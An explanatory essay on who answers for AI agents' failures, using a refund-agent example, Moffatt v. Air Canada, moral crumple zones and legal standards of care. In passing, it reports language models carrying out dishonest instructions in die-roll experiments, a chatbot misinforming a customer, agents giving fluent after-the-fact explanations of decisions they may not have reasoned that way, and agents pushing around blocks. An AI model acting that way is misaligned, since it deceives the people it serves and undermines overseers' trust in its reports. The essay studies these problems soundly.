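# Accountability for AI agents: performance standards, review and responsibility for failures

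## What accountability means, and why AI agents strain it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through tools such as email, payment systems or code. An agent can send a letter that a chatbot would only draft. Companies already let agents pay invoices, answer customers and change software with little human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Accountability for agents concerns who must explain what an agent did, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is inadequate.

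Suppose a retailer has an agent that decides 100,000 refund requests a day. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the returns policy, and either pays the money back or sends a refusal. No employee sees the request unless the customer complains. Clerks used to handle perhaps 100 requests a day each, so the agent does the work of about a thousand of them. Refunds are frequent and the right answer is usually easy to find, so this example makes it fairly clear what is lost when a machine takes over.

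### A clerk's mistake

The word "accountability" has many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Many writers on AI nevertheless start from the same definition, which Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor owes an account to, such as a manager, a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

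The process has three phases: information, debate and judgment. Suppose a customer sends back a €180 coat, and a human clerk refuses the return because 34 days have passed since the order and the policy allows 30. But the retailer promises 30 days from delivery on its website, and the parcel took six days to arrive, so the customer had two days to spare. She complains to the clerk's manager, who becomes the forum.

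In the information phase, the clerk hands over the order record and her note ("34 days, too late"). In the debate phase, the manager asks why she counted from the order date. She answers that she followed the policy sheet on her desk ("30 days from purchase") and that nobody ever showed her the website text. The manager objects that she could have asked. In the judgment phase, the manager decides that her reading was wrong but understandable, pays the customer, tells the clerk to check next time, and rewrites the sheet.

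The clerk loses very little here, but the story still counts as accountability because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He concedes that scholars disagree about including even that possibility in the definition, but he includes it because being held to account would otherwise be no different from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often can't punish anyone but can still get a wrong put right. Kun (2025) takes a stricter view in *Can AI be Accountable?*, arguing that there is no accountability without a sanction.

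The definition excludes transparency and control, though people often call them accountability. A retailer that publishes its refund statistics is transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone, because no particular forum questions it. A manager who gives the clerk orders in advance controls her, but can hold her to account only afterwards.

### Responsibility, answerability and liability

Cranefield and Oren separate a forward-looking sense of responsibility, the duty to carry out a task, from a backward-looking one, in which someone's behaviour led to a failure. The clerk is responsible in both senses, because refund requests are her job and her counting led to the refusal. But a person can be responsible without being accountable. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from Dubnick, a scholar of public administration, about a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty between two strangers.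 The strangers get talking and later marry. The passenger is in a way responsible for the marriage, but nobody will demand an explanation.

Answerability is the part of accountability that involves explaining and justifying what one did. It covers the clerk's note and her conversation with the manager, but not the judgment that follows. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The retailer owes the customer €180 whether or not the manager blames the clerk, and the clerk may never pay any of it.

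Official documents define these terms somewhat differently. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the intergovernmental organisation's AI principles, ties liability to adverse legal implications and says responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, much as above. But its definition of "accountability" includes expecting organisations to ensure that their AI systems function properly throughout their lifetime, and to be able to demonstrate it. That is wider than Bovens's definition, and he would probably call much of it control. When a policymaker and a scholar both demand accountability for agents, the policymaker may therefore want a well-run system, while the scholar wants a hearing after it fails.

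### What the forum judges against

A forum needs a performance standard, a stated level of conduct or results against which it can judge the work. Bovens notes that the literature distinguishes accountability for the product from accountability for the procedure. For AI agents, it helps to divide the procedure further into what the agent does in a single case and what the organisation does around it.

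- A standard for results might allow one wrong refund decision in a thousand over a month.
- A standard for conduct might require the agent to read the whole message, check the delivery date, and pass the case to a person when the policy and the website conflict.
- A standard for process might require the retailer to test the agent on old cases before release, keep a log of every decision, and have staff re-check a sample each week.

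Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others. A clerk who tosses a coin and happens to refund the right customer has met the standard for results in that case but failed the one for conduct. A retailer with excellent tests and logs can still refuse the coat. An agent that is wrong once in a thousand decisions meets the results standard exactly, yet gets 100 requests wrong every day. A manager cannot use a monthly average to decide whether refusing this coat was a fault, meaning a single action that falls short of the agent's performance standard. That decision requires a rule about conduct, or at least an agreed right answer. Which standard matters also depends on who is judging, because courts, auditors and professional bodies apply different criteria, as Bovens points out. One forum may therefore accept a refusal that another rejects.

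### What accountability is for

Punishment is only a small part of accountability. Bovens finds three purposes in the literature on public accountability: to let citizens control those in office, to keep power from concentrating, and to make organisations learn. The rewritten policy sheet serves the third purpose, and it probably matters more to future customers than anything the manager said to the clerk.

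The remedies that the forum can order after a failure also vary. Cranefield and Oren adopt a list of four from work on public services. Redress corrects the error, so the customer gets her refund. Compensation pays for harm caused by the error, such as the cost of her phone calls. A sanction punishes whoever was at fault. A guarantee of non-repetition changes rules, training or monitoring so that the failure does not recur. The differences matter a good deal when the wrongdoer is software, because only a sanction requires a wrongdoer who minds it. The other three remedies require an organisation with money and the power to change how it works.

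### The same mistake, made by an agent

Put the agent in the clerk's place. It reads the same policy sheet, counts from the order date, and refuses the coat.

The information phase may go better than before. If the retailer keeps proper logs, the manager can see the customer's message, the order record, the policy text and the exact moment of the refusal, which is far more than a four-word note. But the log does not show how the model got from those inputs to a refusal. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) lists three obstacles to finding out: neural networks are opaque even to the engineers who build them, vendors keep their systems secret, and the systems are too complex for a person to follow even when fully disclosed. Busuioc wrote before today's agents, about software that advises judges and police officers, so her technical examples are dated, but her complaint about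 secrecy is less so. Staufer and colleagues searched for public information on the safety of 30 leading agents and found none for 135 of 240 entries.

The problem arises in the debate phase. The manager can question the agent, and it will answer fluently. It may even give the clerk's answer, that the sheet reads "from purchase". But the agent composes that answer afterwards, and it could compose an equally fluent one for a decision it never took. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the contrast with the clerk is one of degree. Busuioc describes a related weakness in separate programs that explain a model's output, whose explanations may rest on different variables from those the model used. Kun observes that accounts of AI accountability often leave out the debate and cover only the request for information and the response. This is a serious omission because debate can reveal the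 real cause of a failure, as it did in the clerk's case, where the policy sheet contradicted the website.

Judgment still works in part when the agent is an AI. The manager can refund the customer and correct the sheet, and the correction reaches the whole operation at once, whereas a thousand clerks would each have to be told. The reprimand has no obvious counterpart. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. The retailer can take away the agent's permission to refuse anything above €100, and a loss of permissions after an adverse judgment is a sanction in the ordinary sense. People disagree about whether it gives the agent any reason to behave differently or only limits the damage it can do.

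Treating the retailer as the actor and a court or regulator as the forum avoids the problem, and all three phases can then take place. But the retailer has to justify a decision that none of its employees made, relying on a log and an explanation it cannot easily check.

### Copies, speed, chance and updates

Several features of agents make this worse than a single coat suggests.

The retailer runs many copies of the same model with the same instructions. A clerk who miscounts affects only the requests she handles, and the colleague beside her may count correctly. If the model misreads "purchase", every copy will tend to misread it. If one request in fifty depends on the difference between the two dates, the retailer issues 2,000 wrong refusals a day. Because these errors have one cause, they also make it harder to measure how good the agent is. Competitors' agents may share faults too, because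 nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This remains a guess, though a reasonable one, because they did not test how the agents behave.

Speed also strains accountability. At 100,000 decisions a day, agents make more than one a second. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision gets through 240 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take more than 400 reviewers, and the retailer would have to rehire a large part of its clerks. The governance practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) already find it hard for an organisation to keep human oversight over every agent and every decision. They worry most about agents with permission to change or delete things, where nobody can undo the harm. Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on interviews with 27 AI professionals, distinguish overload in the moment, when decisions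 come faster than anyone can follow, from the erosion of oversight over a longer time. For example, a manager who reads refusals closely in the first month may well have stopped doing so by the sixth.

Chance also affects what an agent does. A language model usually picks its words by drawing from a range of likely continuations, so two runs on similar inputs can end differently. *Follow the Norm* (2026) counts errors that stem from such probabilistic outputs among the barriers to accountability for AI. Two customers may return the same coat on the same day and get opposite answers. If two clerks had made those decisions, the manager could ask each of them why, but the agent's two runs may differ only by chance. If the manager runs the refused case again and gets a refund, the new result neither explains nor excuses the refusal. Copies of the agent therefore share a tendency to go wrong,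 and chance determines which customers are affected.

Finally, the model changes. Its developer may update it while the complaint is still waiting, and the version that refused the coat may then be out of service, which can destroy evidence. A clerk who promises to count from the delivery date will probably still do so next month, but a new version of the model behaves differently in some ways, and the retailer's tests of the old one may no longer hold. Updates also help, because they can correct the AI's behaviour. Kun makes an update the last step of his accountability process, so that a judgment about the AI's past behaviour changes what it does in future.

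### Developer, tool provider, deployer and user

At least four parties are involved when an agent acts. The developer builds the model or the agent (sometimes these are two companies). The tool provider runs the services through which the agent acts, which in the refund case are the order database and the payment system. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, here the retailer. The user gives the agent its task, and here that is the customer who requested the refund and who also lost money.

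Any of them could have caused the refusal of the coat. The developer's model may handle dates badly, or the tool provider's database may have shown the order date in a field labelled "delivered". The retailer wrote an ambiguous policy sheet, and the customer may have typed the wrong order number. Each party can describe its own part truthfully and still point to somebody else's as the cause.

Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can deal with it inside a public organisation. The forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or start with the person at the top and pass the blame down the ranks. It can also treat every member as answerable for the whole, which he thinks is rarely fair, or judge each person by their own contribution, which he thinks is morally the best. Any of these could work to some degree within the retailer, but they mostly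 fail along the chain. The developer and the retailer have no common boss to start from, and judging each party by its contribution requires evidence that opacity, chance and updates make scarce. The forum therefore has to pick one organisation and treat it as the actor.

Opinions differ on which party should be accountable. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, regulators argue that responsibility should lie with the deployer, not the model's vendor. The OECD spreads accountability along the chain according to each party's role and the context. Who pays for the harm is a separate, legal question. The chain can also branch. If the customer uses her own agent to file the request, two agents react to each other, and neither of the people behind them has seen the exchange. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how responsibility in such cases spreads across owners, users and system designers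 until it can't be clearly attributed.

### Four positions

The OECD and Busuioc hold that only people and organisations can answer for an agent, however much it does by itself. Others hold that a forum should judge an agent's conduct by a standard set for agents, and that who bears the consequences is a separate question. A more radical position is that agents themselves should give accounts and face consequences, and Cranefield and Oren have begun to work out what an agent would need to do this. Nguyen and colleagues maintain that some deployments leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which the system causes harm but no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it.

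## The view that only people and organisations can answer for an agent

An agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay a fine or damages, and no court can summon it. People who think that only people and organisations can answer for an agent therefore treat it as a tool and hold whoever put it to work responsible. Even if the customer with the refused coat could win a judgment against the agent, she still would not get her €180. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches tort law at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that the law redresses harm done by a person or corporation that has to respond to a court. A bite victim can sue the owner of a Pomeranian but has nobody to sue if the animal was a wolf.

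The comparison with dogs also helps answer the objection that instruments don't make choices. A dog acts on its own initiative and can surprise its owner, who may have to pay anyway. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, argue more generally that an agent's autonomy does not remove a person's responsibility for what it does. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they point out that courts have always inferred intention from conduct and attribute it even to corporations, which have no minds. In their view, an agent's act can therefore count in law as the retailer's act even though the agent is not a legal person.

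The best argument for the view is probably about incentives. If the retailer could blame the agent for the refusal, it would keep the savings from employing a thousand fewer clerks while its customers paid for the errors. It would also have less reason to rewrite the policy sheet, which only it can change. This argument doesn't depend on what agents are like. Even if the agent had a bank account and paid for the coat itself, the retailer would still have little reason to prevent the next refusal.

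### From a training page to four barriers

The best-known statement of this view is a page apparently from a 1979 internal IBM training course. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". Only photographs of the page seem to survive, so nobody can say much about its author or context.

The IBM page's conclusion does not follow from its premise. If a computer can't be accountable for a decision, a company can reserve the decision for a person, as the IBM rule requires, or let the computer decide and have a person answer for the result. Companies have mostly chosen the second option. A retailer whose agent settles 100,000 refund requests a day is clearly not following the IBM rule, but it is an open question whether anyone actually answers for those decisions.

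In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people were escaping responsibility for computer failures and described four barriers to holding them accountable. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal.

Her first barrier is the problem of many hands, which Bovens found in public organisations. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, and none of them had caused the harm alone. The accountants' institute ICAEW puts the same problem first among seven compliance risks of using AI agents in *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?*

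The second barrier is the habit of regarding bugs as inevitable. Everyone knows that large programs contain errors, so people come to treat a harmful error as nobody's fault. People can make the same excuse for language models, which everyone knows sometimes make things up. But a company can plan for errors that are bound to happen somewhere, and Nissenbaum wanted a demanding standard of care so that people could no longer excuse harm by saying "there are always bugs".

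Blaming the computer is the third barrier. Nissenbaum had in mind bank clerks and airline ticket agents who tell a customer that the computer made the mistake. The excuse works because the computer did produce the wrong output, but it hides the role of the people who chose, programmed or failed to check the computer.

The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong property rights in their programs but use licences to disclaim responsibility for what the programs do. The practice continues with AI agents. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the updated commercial terms of one large AI provider make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

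All four barriers are ways in which people avoid blame, and they have little to do with whether a machine could deserve it. Nissenbaum's article is therefore a better guide than the IBM page, because agreeing that only people can answer for an agent does not ensure that any of them will.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A small legal dispute over a plane ticket tested the third barrier. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer.

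That was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not accept such claims after travel. Moffatt booked two one-way flights at full price, for $794.98 and $845.38 in Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But Air Canada would not pay the refund. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

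Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on written evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and press accounts often attribute that claim to the airline itself. Air Canada never explained why it should escape liability. Rivers called the submission "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

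Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada's main factual defence was that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why a customer should trust one page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another. The airline's defence based on the terms of its tariff failed because it never supplied the relevant part as evidence.

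He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88, so Moffatt seems to have lost $20 to two slips in human arithmetic.)

The decision fits the instrument view very well. The customer got redress because a statement on Air Canada's website was false and there was no evidence that the company had taken care. Nobody had to establish how the chatbot produced its answer or settle what a chatbot is, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of software it was.

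The case does not support much more than this. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today notes, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law about automated tools that a company had programmed in advance. The facts also made the case unusually easy to decide, because one company ran the whole website, the customer had a screenshot, and the chatbot's answer contradicted a written policy. The chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might have paid the refund or cancelled the ticket. The tribunal got Moffatt's money back but did not order the airline to find out what had gone wrong.

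### What the regulators took from it, and what they left open

The clearest official statement of the view came two and a half years later, from the United Kingdom. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four regulators, which cover competition, financial services, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026 they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on personal AI agents, which buy things or deal with businesses on a user's behalf. They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce*, 2026). They also said that existing law applies to agents and that they "will not hesitate" to use their powers.

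The regulators thus accept the IBM page's premise but not its conclusion, since they let agents make decisions and hold the deployer responsible. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the financial regulator holds senior managers as well as the firm responsible for compliance, even when another company supplied the AI system.

There is a little evidence that this works. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK that November, the competition regulator raised concerns about the consumer terms and Meta changed them, while the data protection regulator obtained a voluntary monitoring arrangement (Legal 500, *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK*, 2026). Nobody could have changed Meta's conduct by questioning Muse. But these talks concerned a product's terms and monitoring around the time of its launch, so they don't show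 how a regulator would deal with many bad decisions by an agent whose behaviour its deployer can't explain.

The instrument view also does not fully settle which person has to answer. The joint statement holds the organisation that deploys the agent responsible, but the same regulators also ask businesses to think about who is responsible if something goes wrong. In the United States, a federal appeals court considered an AI shopping agent made by Perplexity, which Amazon wanted to keep off its site. It decided, on the evidence so far, that when someone sends the agent to Amazon's site, a computer misuse law treats that user as the one gaining access. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the European Commission has proposed consumer rules on a similar premise, though it would also place duties on the company that offers the agent.

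These positions are compatible because whose act something is and who owes a duty of care are different legal questions. But the view that only people and organisations can answer for an agent excludes only the agent itself, and leaves open which of them is responsible. If nobody has decided this in advance, the easiest person to find is usually the one who was closest when the failure happened.

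### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame despite having little control over its behaviour, which protects the reputations of the system and its makers instead.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft without understanding what was happening. A pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, which were real. Elish drew attention to the years of automation that had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and to the design that returned control to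 them just as the airspeed readings became unreliable.

A self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case, because its operator had plainly failed at her job by looking at her phone. But federal investigators also found that the software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but had not correctly predicted her path, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while it was under computer control. Uber had also cut its test car crews from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment.

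The refund agent could easily produce a crumple zone. Suppose the retailer wants a human in the process and asks one employee to approve 2,400 refusals a day, which leaves her 12 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. She approves the refusal to refund the coat, the customer complains, and the log shows her name beside the decision. Formally, a person has answered for the agent, but she had no realistic chance of catching the mistake.

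Some experimental evidence suggests that people do shift blame in this direction. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants recruited online. Everyone read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants. The second member was a human colleague for some participants and an AI system for others, and the story did not indicate which member had made the mistake. Depending on the version, participants imagined themselves on the team or judged an employee, then used sliders to set the human's share of responsibility from 0 to 100.

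| Experiment | Person judged | Partner was an AI | Partner was a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 participants) | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602), serious error | An employee | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor error | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296) | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 (601) | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner every time, even when this meant that participants blamed themselves. In the second experiment, participants also saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and a statistical analysis attributed slightly under half of the effect to that difference. Neither feeling threatened by AI nor beliefs about whether the AI has a mind explained the result.

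The effect is consistent, but its meaning is less clear than the crumple-zone reading suggests. Participants judged imagined cases, the researchers did not preregister the studies, and the first effect was small. In the later experiments, participants could only divide blame between the employee and the AI, so they could not blame the bank that had designed the work or the company that sold it the AI. Holders of the instrument view could even complain that participants blamed people too little, since in the second experiment they assigned about 35 points out of 100 to software, which can't respond to blame. The studies do support a narrower worry, that when people don't know who caused a failure and have to choose between an employee and an AI, they lean towards blaming the employee without any evidence against her.

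### What people ask machines to do

The people who delegate a task to an agent may have more to answer for than their distance from it suggests. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The basic task was to report die rolls for money. Higher numbers paid more, so participants could gain by lying.

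When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it. Some wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report after a roll of three, and about 75% of them were honest. Some chose example data for the machine to learn from, which led to more cheating. The last group set only a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, and 12 to 16% were honest.

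People probably find a vague instruction more comfortable to give, because someone who moves a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie, or think of themselves as having done so. In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. They did not consistently ask the model to cheat more often than the human. But the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents, many of whom refused even though cheating would have paid them too. Warnings against dishonesty reduced the models' compliance, especially when the warnings prohibited the specific kind of cheating, but usually did not eliminate it.

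The sums in these studies were small, and newer models may refuse more often. The result about vague goals doesn't depend on the model, though, because it concerns what people asked for. It partly supports the instrument view, since the dishonesty began with a person, but it also shows why that person may be hard to catch. A retail manager who tells the agent to cut refund costs by a fifth has not ordered anyone to refuse a valid return. A forum that looks only for someone who gave that order will find nobody, and the employee with 12 seconds per case will look most responsible.

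### Authority over the process

Defenders of the instrument view can answer the crumple-zone objection without assigning any blame to the agent, by saying that responsibility should follow authority over the process. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that the law should give less weight to whether a human is nominally in the loop and more to who delegated authority to the system. An organisation that lets an agent act without prior human review has made a choice, and they think legal duties should follow from that choice.

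In the refund case, the forum would begin with the manager who set the cost target and whoever decided that the agent could refuse a return without asking anyone. It would also ask who gave one employee 2,400 cases a day. The employee would answer only for what she could control. If she had approved refusals without opening them despite having ample time, she would be at fault, just as the Uber operator was at fault for watching a phone. But her failure would not excuse the people who designed the job. In the Uber case, a forum would likewise have examined the company's decisions about the braking and the crew from the start.

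This reply requires organisations to do a good deal before anything goes wrong. Artzt and deVadoss want them to define an agent's authority in advance and, when several companies are involved, to allocate responsibility explicitly so that courts don't have to reconstruct it afterwards. The retailer would need a dated record of who set the agent's goals and permissions and who could suspend it, perhaps with a named owner for each agent. Without that record, a forum that tries to trace who had authority over the agent will probably end up back at the person named in the log.

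Human review has to change as well. Artzt and deVadoss call oversight meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. The four UK regulators took a similar position in a March 2026 discussion paper, which was not formal policy. According to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, they wanted people to do more than rubber-stamp decisions with legal or other significant consequences. The retailer's reviewer has too little time to meet Artzt and deVadoss's standard. The retailer could give her fewer cases, or it could admit that the agent decides and take her name off the refusals. The second option is cheaper and honest, but under this rule the retailer would remain fully responsible for the refusals.

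Authority can be divided. The retailer sets the permissions, but the developer trains the model and can change it overnight, and the retailer can't inspect what changed. A strict defender of the view would reply that the retailer chose to rely on a system it couldn't inspect, and that this choice is enough to make it answer to the customer, however the two companies later share the loss. That seems right in the case of the refused coat. It is less obviously right when a careful deployer could not have foreseen the failure, which is the kind of case that prompts talk of responsibility gaps. Even when the forum knows who had authority, it knows only whom to question. To decide whether the refusal was a fault, it also has to know how well the agent should have handled the request.

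## The view that an agent's conduct needs a standard of its own

The manager who reviews the refused coat can see that the refusal was wrong without knowing what went on inside the agent. She can compare it with what a good clerk would have done, such as checking when the parcel arrived. On this view, a forum can judge an agent's conduct by an external standard without assuming that the agent intended anything, and a person or company then answers for the result. People who hold this view mostly agree with the instrument view about who should answer, but they add that the forum should judge the agent's act as well as the decisions of the people who set its targets and permissions.

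Courts have long judged people in this way. In 1881 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes pointed out that a man born clumsy hurts his neighbours as much as a careless one, and that courts therefore hold both to the same standard. A driver who hits a cyclist cannot escape liability by proving that he was doing his best. Since this standard does not depend on effort, it should not matter much that a machine makes none.

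### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) begin with a loophole in the many legal rules that depend on what the defendant intended. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If AI systems have no intentions, a company could escape such rules by having software speak for it.

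Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies that courts already use for people and corporations. A court can ascribe an intention by presuming that the agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can apply an objective standard, which compares the conduct with that of a hypothetical reasonable person and ignores the actual state of mind. Suppose the refund agent falsely tells a customer that the shop never takes back coats, and she gives up. Under the first remedy, a court would treat the agent as having meant her to give up, because that was foreseeable. Under the second, it would ask whether a retailer taking reasonable care would have let its agent send such a message.

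Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law requires proof of a guilty mind chiefly to protect liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. If courts punished honest mistakes about public figures, people would say less, and some of what they left unsaid would be true and valuable. A program can't be frightened into silence in this way. Ayres and Balkin consider the reply that readers also have an interest in what the program writes, and answer that readers' interests don't excuse a human speaker who defames someone with actual malice. That seems right, but part of the problem remains, because a developer that fears liability for every unreasonable statement may train its model to avoid public figures altogether.

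They also say that people generally should not owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. If an agent makes a contract, the company behind it can't plead that it didn't know what the agent was doing. If an agent manages a client's savings, the company owes the same very high level of care that a human adviser would.

In some cases Ayres and Balkin would be stricter with machines than with people. Where a human is liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, they would hold the people behind a program liable for merely unreasonable conduct. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, a 2021 article, explains that a person is reckless only if they knowingly take a risk that is unacceptable by an external benchmark. Ayres and Balkin would keep the external benchmark but would not require awareness of the risk.

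Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are less willing to abandon intention. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. A court using these factors could presumably distinguish an agent that tried several ways around a block from one that misread a date.

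It is less clear that Ayres and Balkin offer a standard for the agent. When they discuss false statements by language models, they compare the model with a defectively designed product. They reject the comparison with a journalist, who is expected to check sources, because models don't work like that. The court would then examine how the designers chose the training material, filtered the output, tested the model and warned its users. Those are standards for process, and a forum could apply all of them without deciding whether refusing the coat was a fault.

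### The reasonable robot

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that courts should judge a manufacturer by the test they apply to people if it can show that its autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then consider what the machine did, such as whether a car braked when a reasonable driver would have, and would not need to examine its design. The human test is more lenient because a human driver is liable only for carelessness, whereas Abbott argues that manufacturers are probably liable for accidents their autonomous machines cause even if nobody was careless. He thinks the change would encourage companies to automate wherever doing so reduces accidents.

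Abbott (2020) later turned the idea into a general principle in *The Reasonable Robot*, arguing that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. Ayres and Balkin break this principle whenever they drop the requirement of intention for machines alone. The disagreement probably comes from their examples. Abbott mostly considers accidents, and a pedestrian's broken leg is the same injury whether a human or an AI was driving. Ayres and Balkin mostly consider speech, where there is a reason to be lenient with people that doesn't apply to software. Neither reason for treating humans differently has much force in the refund case.

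Abbott also says that once computers are safer than people, courts should judge people against computers. Abbott borrows a phrase from Holmes to say that we are all "hasty and awkward" compared with the reasonable computer. A driver could then be at fault for braking more slowly than a computer would have, even if no human could have braked faster. This might well reduce accidents by getting people to give up driving, but it would be hard on anyone who can't afford a self-driving car.

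*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts aren't equipped to judge an agent's acts, because most judges and juries lack the machine-learning expertise to decide whether an AI's output was reasonable. It instead proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for the agent's interface and architecture. An agent would need built-in points at which it checks the limits of its task before acting, which might stop a personal agent from committing its user to a large sponsorship payment. For agents that run for weeks, a single permission prompt at the start is not enough, and the standard also calls for logs that show when the agent drifted from its task.

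Such checks are useful, and one of them might have prevented the mistake about the coat. But the objection seems overstated for ordinary work. Anyone can see that 34 days after the order was only 28 days after delivery, so a court needs an expert only to find out why the agent got this wrong. If the agent designed bridges, the court would also need an expert to tell whether it had made a mistake, as it already does when a human engineer is on trial.

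### What to compare the agent with

A forum needs a standard of comparison to call an agent's conduct reasonable. The main candidates are a competent human doing the same job, the best available system, and the developer's own published account of how its model should behave.

A competent human is the most familiar benchmark, and customers already know roughly what to expect from one. But this benchmark doesn't specify how expert the human should be. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, suggests holding an agent built for one field to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent working in the same field. For example, a dedicated refund agent would have to match an experienced refund clerk. However, well-resourced companies may avoid the higher standard by leaving specialised agents to smaller firms, whose agents may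 be less safe.

A more serious objection is that human standards assume far fewer decisions than AI agents may make. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents, potentially billions of them, may make rapid small decisions that are each harmless but together destructive. Each decision could be what a competent person would have done. For instance, a sensible clerk might offer one nervous customer a voucher instead of cash, but an agent that did so thousands of times a day would have changed the returns policy. The natural reply is to keep the human benchmark for single decisions and add a separate standard for their combined effect. This works as long as somebody is responsible for checking the combined effect, which no individual clerk ever had to do.

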